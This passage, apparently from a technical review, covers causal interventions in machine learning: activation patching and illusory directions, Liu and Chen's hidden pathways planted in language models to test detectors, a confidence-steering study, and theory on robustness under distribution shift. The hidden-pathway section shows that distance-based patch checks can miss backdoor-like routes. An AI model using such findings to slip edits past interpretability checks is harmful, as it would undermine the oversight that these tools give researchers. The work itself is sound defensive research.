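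Makelov and colleagues focus on the reduction in preference because several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues object that this measure can exaggerate tiny effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the model's behaviour is essentially the same. Their warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to this experiment, because the correct name was initially about 33 times as likely as the wrong one and a reduction of 46.7% would leave it about 6.5 times as likely.

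Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output and checks whether the rest still works. In the copying network, the third unit carries the input, and removing that part changes the unit's direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change to 5.

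But that figure depends on using the vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one. With the vector rescaled to that length, the patch gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

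Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one memorised answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues consider these effects real properties of how networks distribute information across units. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "illusory" and "genuine" are arbitrary in the copying network, where rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction the genuine one. But in GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the feed-forward module with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The patch shows that the direction in the module can influence the answer, but not that GPT-2 normally uses the module to signal name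 position, and the result for the whole module is evidence that it doesn't.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which edits work through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each added unit becomes active only if a certain combination of activations exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the additions don't change the model's normal answers. When an edit gave the expected answer, they switched off the added units and checked whether the answer changed back. They did this for about 1.4 million edits, on tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

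On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an edited activation is from natural ones were worse than guessing at detecting false successes, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Edits that succeeded through an added pathway were often closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded normally. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small edit can trigger an added pathway, whereas changing the answer through the normal pathway often takes a larger edit.

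These results are a problem for tools that rely on distance. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) labels a patch pernicious if it is far from natural activations and substantially affects the output. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUC of that distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

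Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted every later neuron they monitored to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also considers combinations helped in some cases, but not reliably.

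DAS was particularly likely to use the added pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with easily detected pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all successes to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes on models with these pathways were still false.

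The added pathways show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. A possible exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs. When the researchers excluded the model's main directions of variation from the search, about 30% of DAS's successes relied on such neurons. They also tested this check on the models with added pathways, where it caught 80% to 94% of false successes that involved out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. False successes of the second kind could therefore be common in unmodified models without the check detecting them.

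### Control edits in a study of stated confidence

Researchers can also include controls in their own experiments, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did at Google DeepMind in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They investigated whether a language model estimates its confidence while it is answering or only when someone asks. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

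Researchers suspected that the model stores an estimate at the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. To test this, they replaced the representation of every word in the answer with an average, which reduced the model's stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer. In layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token, as a control, recovered −1.4%.

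Steering showed the same contrast, with large effects at the line break and none at the control position. To check whether the edits were unnaturally large, Kumaran and colleagues measured the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths between activations before and after each edit. They compared both measures with the variation between natural activations for different questions.

| Edit in layer 25 | Cosine similarity, line break | Cosine similarity, control | Length ratio, line break | Length ratio, control |
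|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original activation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Weaker steering | 0.999 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Stronger steering | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.993 to 0.995 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Middle 90% of natural pairs | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.11 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their edits stayed within natural variation, but the stronger steering had cosine similarities below the natural range at both positions. The comparison between positions is more convincing. Edits of similar size had very different effects at the two positions, so the effect at the line break was not just a result of disturbing the network.

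The similarity check is much weaker evidence that the edits were natural. The weaker steering vector was about 6% as long as the activation. Adding a vector of that length in any direction can't lower the cosine similarity below √(1 − 0.06²), or about 0.998, or move the length ratio outside 0.94 to 1.06. The edit would therefore have passed the check even if natural activations never varied in that direction.

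The control at the next token can't rule out a hidden pathway either, because edits there would not affect a pathway that starts at the line break. Adding a random vector of the same length at the line break would test whether the direction matters. Beckmann and colleagues used random directions this way when they edited the taxi model's position.

In another experiment, which partly fills this gap, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the model's confidence on high-confidence questions, and the reverse swap raised its confidence on low-confidence ones. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. Each inserted activation had occurred naturally in its original run, but combining it with the new question was artificial.

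In another experiment, they blocked the flow of information instead of inserting an activation. With a short prompt, they stopped the position where the model states its confidence from using information from the line break. This changed up to about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked the control token. With the longer prompt from the main experiments, blocking the line break had no more effect than blocking the control, possibly because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between.

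Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, shows why it helps to combine different kinds of edit. Restoring the activation at the line break again recovered much of the lost confidence. But replacing it with an average, while leaving the rest of the text intact, had no more effect than the same edit at the control position. The activation can therefore influence the model's stated confidence but isn't necessary for it, probably because the written reasoning contains much of the same information.

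## What the cases share, where they differ, and what theory requires

In all eight cases, someone sets a variable that normally takes its value from something else, and an accurate model then gives a wrong or misleading answer. In the table comparing the cases, "ordinary accuracy" means accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, or whatever check researchers usually use in its place.

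| Case | What someone changed | What the training data lacked | Could ordinary accuracy reveal the fault? | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk scores | Who gets treated | Outcomes under the new policy, or a record of the confounders | No, and it can rise while patients do worse | Estimating the risk under each treatment |
| Simulated survey respondents | The treatment described in the prompt | Text in which the treatment is unrelated to the kind of person | No, realistic answers can give wrong effects | Partly: fuller personas, describing the experiment, training on human answers |
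| Brain models | Stimulation | Variation in the input | No | Recordings with varied stimulation |
| Cell models | A gene's activity | The edit, the pair of edits or the kind of cell | Only on held-out edits, with a suitable score | Partly: data on the same edits in other cells, better gene descriptions |
| Climate emulators | Sea temperature or carbon dioxide | Warmer oceans, and separate variation of the two | Mostly not, though a weak recent trend was a hint | Simulations that vary the two separately, and sometimes built-in physics |
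| Route-predicting transformer | Some of the turns | Rides that are both long and far from their destination | No | Partly: random routes, a stronger position signal |
| Altered inputs | One feature or several words | The combinations that the change creates | No, models can agree on all real data | Restricted shuffling or retraining, which also change the question |
| Altered activations | An internal value | Natural runs with the same combination of values | No, and the edit can give the right answer by the wrong route | Partly: checks on later layers, control edits |

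Several of the repairs supplied data in which someone had varied the relevant input, such as pulses of stimulation or random levels of carbon dioxide. Likewise, the models of the mouse visual cortex did well because the experimenters had chosen the videos. But for explanations, no amount of data can settle whether a SHAP value should describe the function or reflect the data, because these are different questions.

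### When more data of the same kind helps

A larger sample reduces random error but not the error from confounding. With 10,000 supplement takers, the standard error of the estimated 74% rate of good health is about 0.4 percentage points, and with a million it is about 0.04. In world A, where the supplement is inert, the error from confounding is 24 points at either sample size.

More data helps if the relevant cases are rare but present and the records include the variables that matter. For example, if the confounder Z is recorded, going from 1,000 records to 100,000 cuts the standard error for the rare people with X=1 and Z=0 from 5.7 points to 0.57.

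More data of the same kind should help in only some of these cases. Falasca's reduced climate model had too few months of data to learn its noise accurately, so a longer simulation should help. A longer recording of an unstimulated brain would not show how strongly it responds to stimulation, and more records from a hospital that treats everyone would not show what happens to untreated patients.

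Data from new places can help, but the analyst still has to know why the places differ. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they apply a standard remedy for covariate shift and give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated.

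A change in P(Y|X) is similarly ambiguous. Butler and colleagues point out that it can occur because the process producing the outcome has changed, because a hidden confounder has become more or less common, or because the hospital records a different selection of patients. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Even if we know the exact distributions before and after a shift, we may not be able to tell what change produced it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that someone alters so that it shows heads 75% of the time. The change might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both give 75% heads for a fair coin, but a coin that starts with 90% heads would end up with 95% under the first change and 55% under the second.

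### What robustness to many shifts implies

A predictor can be accurate on one distribution without causal knowledge, but Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that accuracy across many shifts requires it for a broad class of decision tasks.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Prediction is a special case where the decision is the predicted label and utility rises as error falls. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and its own.

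The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or swapping yes and no. The theorem also includes random mixtures of these interventions, and it has three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that influence the utility. Diagnosing a patient usually meets this condition, and steering a robot does not.
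- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe. It may know which shift has occurred, but it can't retrain afterwards.

If the agent is optimal under all these shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. This holds for all tasks except a set of measure zero. One exception is a task in which a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model, which may lack some weak causal links. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Richens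 and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent may bet on whether a random person in the supplement example will be in good health. The bet pays 3 if the person is in good health and costs 1 otherwise, so it is worth taking if the probability of good health is above 1/4. We tell the agent that everyone will take the supplement and that, with probability 1 − q, something else will also force the person into poor health. The probability of good health is then q × P(Y=1|do(X=1)). As we raise q from 0 to 1, an optimal agent starts to bet at

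q* = 0.25 / P(Y=1|do(X=1)).

This threshold is 0.50 in world A and 0.34 in world B, where the supplement works. We know the payoffs, so we can calculate the interventional probability from the threshold alone. If nobody takes the supplement, the threshold is 0.50 in world A and 0.96 in world B. The threshold in world A is the same either way, so the supplement has no effect there.

The full proof applies this method to one variable at a time while interventions hold all the others fixed. The free variable then depends only on its direct causes. If changing the value of a fixed variable changes the free variable's distribution, the fixed variable is one of those causes. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes.

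### Why one test distribution is not enough

The records of X and Y are identical in both worlds, but an agent has to bet differently in each to bet well in both. No training method can produce such an agent from those records alone, because it would have to return the same agent in either world. The theorem requires low regret on a very large set of distributions, while high held-out accuracy means low regret on one. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a predictor with high held-out accuracy has learned a causal model.

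Richens and Everitt make the same point about a classifier. With enough examples it can learn P(X,Y), but that distribution could arise whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Adapting to a known change in the features or the label requires knowing which is the cause. Unlabelled data from a shifted setting can sometimes help. For instance, if an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the features, the label must influence the features.

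The theorem requires robustness to far more shifts than most applications do. A hospital may need a score that works under two treatment policies, not under every change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would imply some causal knowledge, but less than a full model. "Learning" a causal model here means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies. The agent need not store it in any recognisable form.

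The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment is less important. Richens and Everitt used it mainly to simplify the proofs, and in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan published an extension to tasks where they do.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A related result concerns new goals instead of new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can observe the state of an environment with a finite number of states. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The paper assumes that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

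The proof again offers the agent a choice. Suppose it must try action a in state s 100 times. Before starting, it chooses whether to aim for at most k arrivals in s′ or for more than k. If the true probability is 0.3, a capable agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate P̂ of the probability, with an error of at most

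|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails. But an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal even when its choices give no information about the probabilities.

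Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe the whole state. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" still has at least half the best possible chance of success, though its choices reveal nothing.

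Reaching new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose each state consists of two variables that change together. An agent that knows how likely each combination is after each action can plan perfectly without knowing which variable influences the other. It would need to know that if someone started to control one of the variables from outside.

These theorems show that a competent agent must have certain knowledge, but they don't show that an agent that fails lacks it. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have a good model but plan badly, in which case examining its internal states could reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. Similarly, the taxi model trained on random walks took illegal turns despite having a largely accurate map.

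### Invariance and its price

Without a full causal model, a developer might look for relations that stay the same when other things change. The usual candidate is the relation between an outcome Y and its direct causes. P(Y|direct causes) should not change when we intervene on the causes or on other variables, as long as the process that produces Y is unaffected. Researchers call this property *invariance*. In world A, Z is the only direct cause of good health. A predictor that uses only Z gives an 80% or 20% chance of good health, depending on the value of Z, and both figures remain correct when everyone takes the supplement.

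*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) discusses a case in which the direct cause is missing from the records. A model predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. The missing cause is smoking, which causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the relation between aspirin and cancer differs too.

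Leaving out aspirin doesn't help, because the meaning of chest pain depends on how many patients have taken a drug that relieves it. No combination of the two features has a stable relation to cancer. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict from an interventional distribution, P(cancer|do(aspirin), pain), which treats each patient's aspirin use as if someone had assigned it. In this example, it is proportional to

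P(cancer) × P(pain|cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor depends on who gets aspirin, and both can be estimated from the records.

Suppose that 10% of patients in each hospital have cancer, and that among aspirin takers, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without cancer have chest pain.

| | Hospital 1: aspirin mostly for smokers | Hospital 2: aspirin regardless of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among aspirin takers | 20% | 10% |
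| Cancer among aspirin takers with chest pain | 50% | 31% |
| Ordinary model trained in hospital 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Interventional model trained in hospital 1 | 31% | 31% |

The interventional model predicts correctly in hospital 2, where the ordinary model is badly wrong. But its prediction in hospital 1 is much too low, because it ignores the information that aspirin use gives about smoking. Giving up that accuracy for stability is worthwhile only if the prescribing policy is likely to change enough.

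### Do causal features generalise better?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the invariance idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models on some domains and test them on others.

For each task, the researchers used existing research to sort the features. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 features as clearly causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features included these 4 and others, such as obesity and diet, that diabetes can also influence. Six features, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. The researchers then trained many kinds of model on each set, about 42,000 models in all.

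Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell significantly less than the causal models' did in seven tasks. The causal models often did little more than predict the most common outcome. In all five tasks with features that were probably effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Training methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

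Nastl and Hardt emphasise that these results don't contradict the theory. Invariance guarantees the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. When the shifts are mild, as in hospital 1, a model that uses every correlation can be more accurate. In their simulations, causal features did better only under strong shifts.

The guarantee also requires that the features include every direct cause of the outcome and that the process producing the outcome be the same in every domain. Social data rarely meet these conditions. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

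Using all features might also work best simply because domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, and every kind occurs in the training data. Under such a shift, called covariate shift within the support, the best classifier is the same in every domain, so causal knowledge offers no advantage.

Testing a model on a new group of people is also different from testing it under a new policy. None of the 16 tests involved hospitals acting on a score, for example. Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may be useful for predicting the risk of dying from pneumonia outside hospital. The asthma pattern in that task would reverse if hospitals used the score for admissions. Their study is therefore good evidence against discarding useful features whenever a model moves to a new population, but weak evidence about interventions that break the relations between features and outcome.

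### Training on some interventional data

A developer with some interventional data can add it to the training set and also use it to constrain the model's internal representations. Suppose A normally influences B, but in some examples an experimenter has set B at random. A and B are independent in those examples, so the model's internal representations of them should be too. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, train models to meet this requirement.

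The main test uses points arranged in the shape of a windmill. A determines which blades a point lies on, and B determines its distance from the centre. B normally equals A, but in the interventional examples a coin toss sets B. A network has to predict A and B from the point's position. The boundary for A is curved and harder to learn than the one for B, so the network tends to infer A from B.

A standard network trained on 39,600 ordinary examples and 400 interventional ones identified A correctly in 99.97% of ordinary cases but only 58.6% of interventional ones. Giving both kinds of example equal weight in training raised accuracy on interventional cases to 68.7% but lowered it on ordinary cases to 93.2%.

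The new method, RepLIn, adds two terms to the usual training error. The first penalises statistical dependence between the representations of A and B, but only on interventional examples. The second rewards dependence between each representation and its own label, because representations that contained no information would also satisfy the first term. The table gives a fuller comparison of accuracy for A on interventional examples, averaged over five runs.

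| Interventional share of training data | Standard training, equal weights | Best of six other robust methods | RepLIn, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 78.4% |

Standard training did little better with 50% interventional data than with 1%. Sreekumar and Boddeti explain why using a linear version of the problem. If the training data include any ordinary examples, in which B carries extra information about A, the model with the lowest average error relies partly on B. More data in the same proportions would only bring the trained model closer to that one.

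RepLIn also helped with photographs of faces, in which the researchers had created an artificial link between smiling and gender. The drop in accuracy on interventional data was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than with standard training. In some photographs that the standard model misclassified, its prediction about smiling relied on hair or a hat, whereas RepLIn's relied on the mouth.

RepLIn's benefit depends on having enough interventional data. In a test with five variables, it raised accuracy for one of them from about 80% to 95% when half the data were interventional, but brought no clear gain when 10% or less were. The method also requires the developer to know which examples are interventional, which variable the experimenters set, and what normally influences that variable. A gene-editing experiment could supply much of this information, but ordinary hospital records usually could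 not.

### Is special causal notation necessary?

All these methods require assumptions about what an intervention leaves unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether stating these assumptions requires a special language. Pearl has said that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The statistician Andrew Gelman is baffled that Pearl complicates statistical problems by adding a causal structure.

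Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree with Gelman about what is necessary. They regard the do-operator as a convenient shorthand for the part of their recommended joint model that describes the altered setting.

The records from the supplement example show what the notation has to express. There are two equally correct ways to write their joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

Suppose we now set X to 1. If we replace P(X) and keep P(Y|X), the probability of good health is 0.74, which is correct if the supplement improves health. If we instead replace P(X|Y) and keep P(Y), the probability stays at 0.50, which is correct if good health leads people to take supplements. Ordinary probability can express either assumption, but the records are equally consistent with both.

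In a causal graph, the direction of the arrow between X and Y represents this choice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that this can confuse people who know graphs only as a way to describe correlations. Either direction describes the correlations equally well here, but the direction matters for predicting the effect of an intervention.

Authors who favour causal models reply that purely statistical descriptions omit important information. Butler and colleagues argue that terms such as "covariate shift" don't distinguish between causes that need different remedies, and that a causal graph makes the analyst state which process has changed. Pearl's later work distinguishes associational concepts from causal ones, instead of statistics from causality. Mlodozeniec and colleagues find this clearer, but they object that it labels as causal many ideas that statisticians already used, such as methods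 for handling changing conditions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that causal notation and its rules are useful. Their approach is more flexible, but a causal graph is more compact because one diagram covers many possible interventions.
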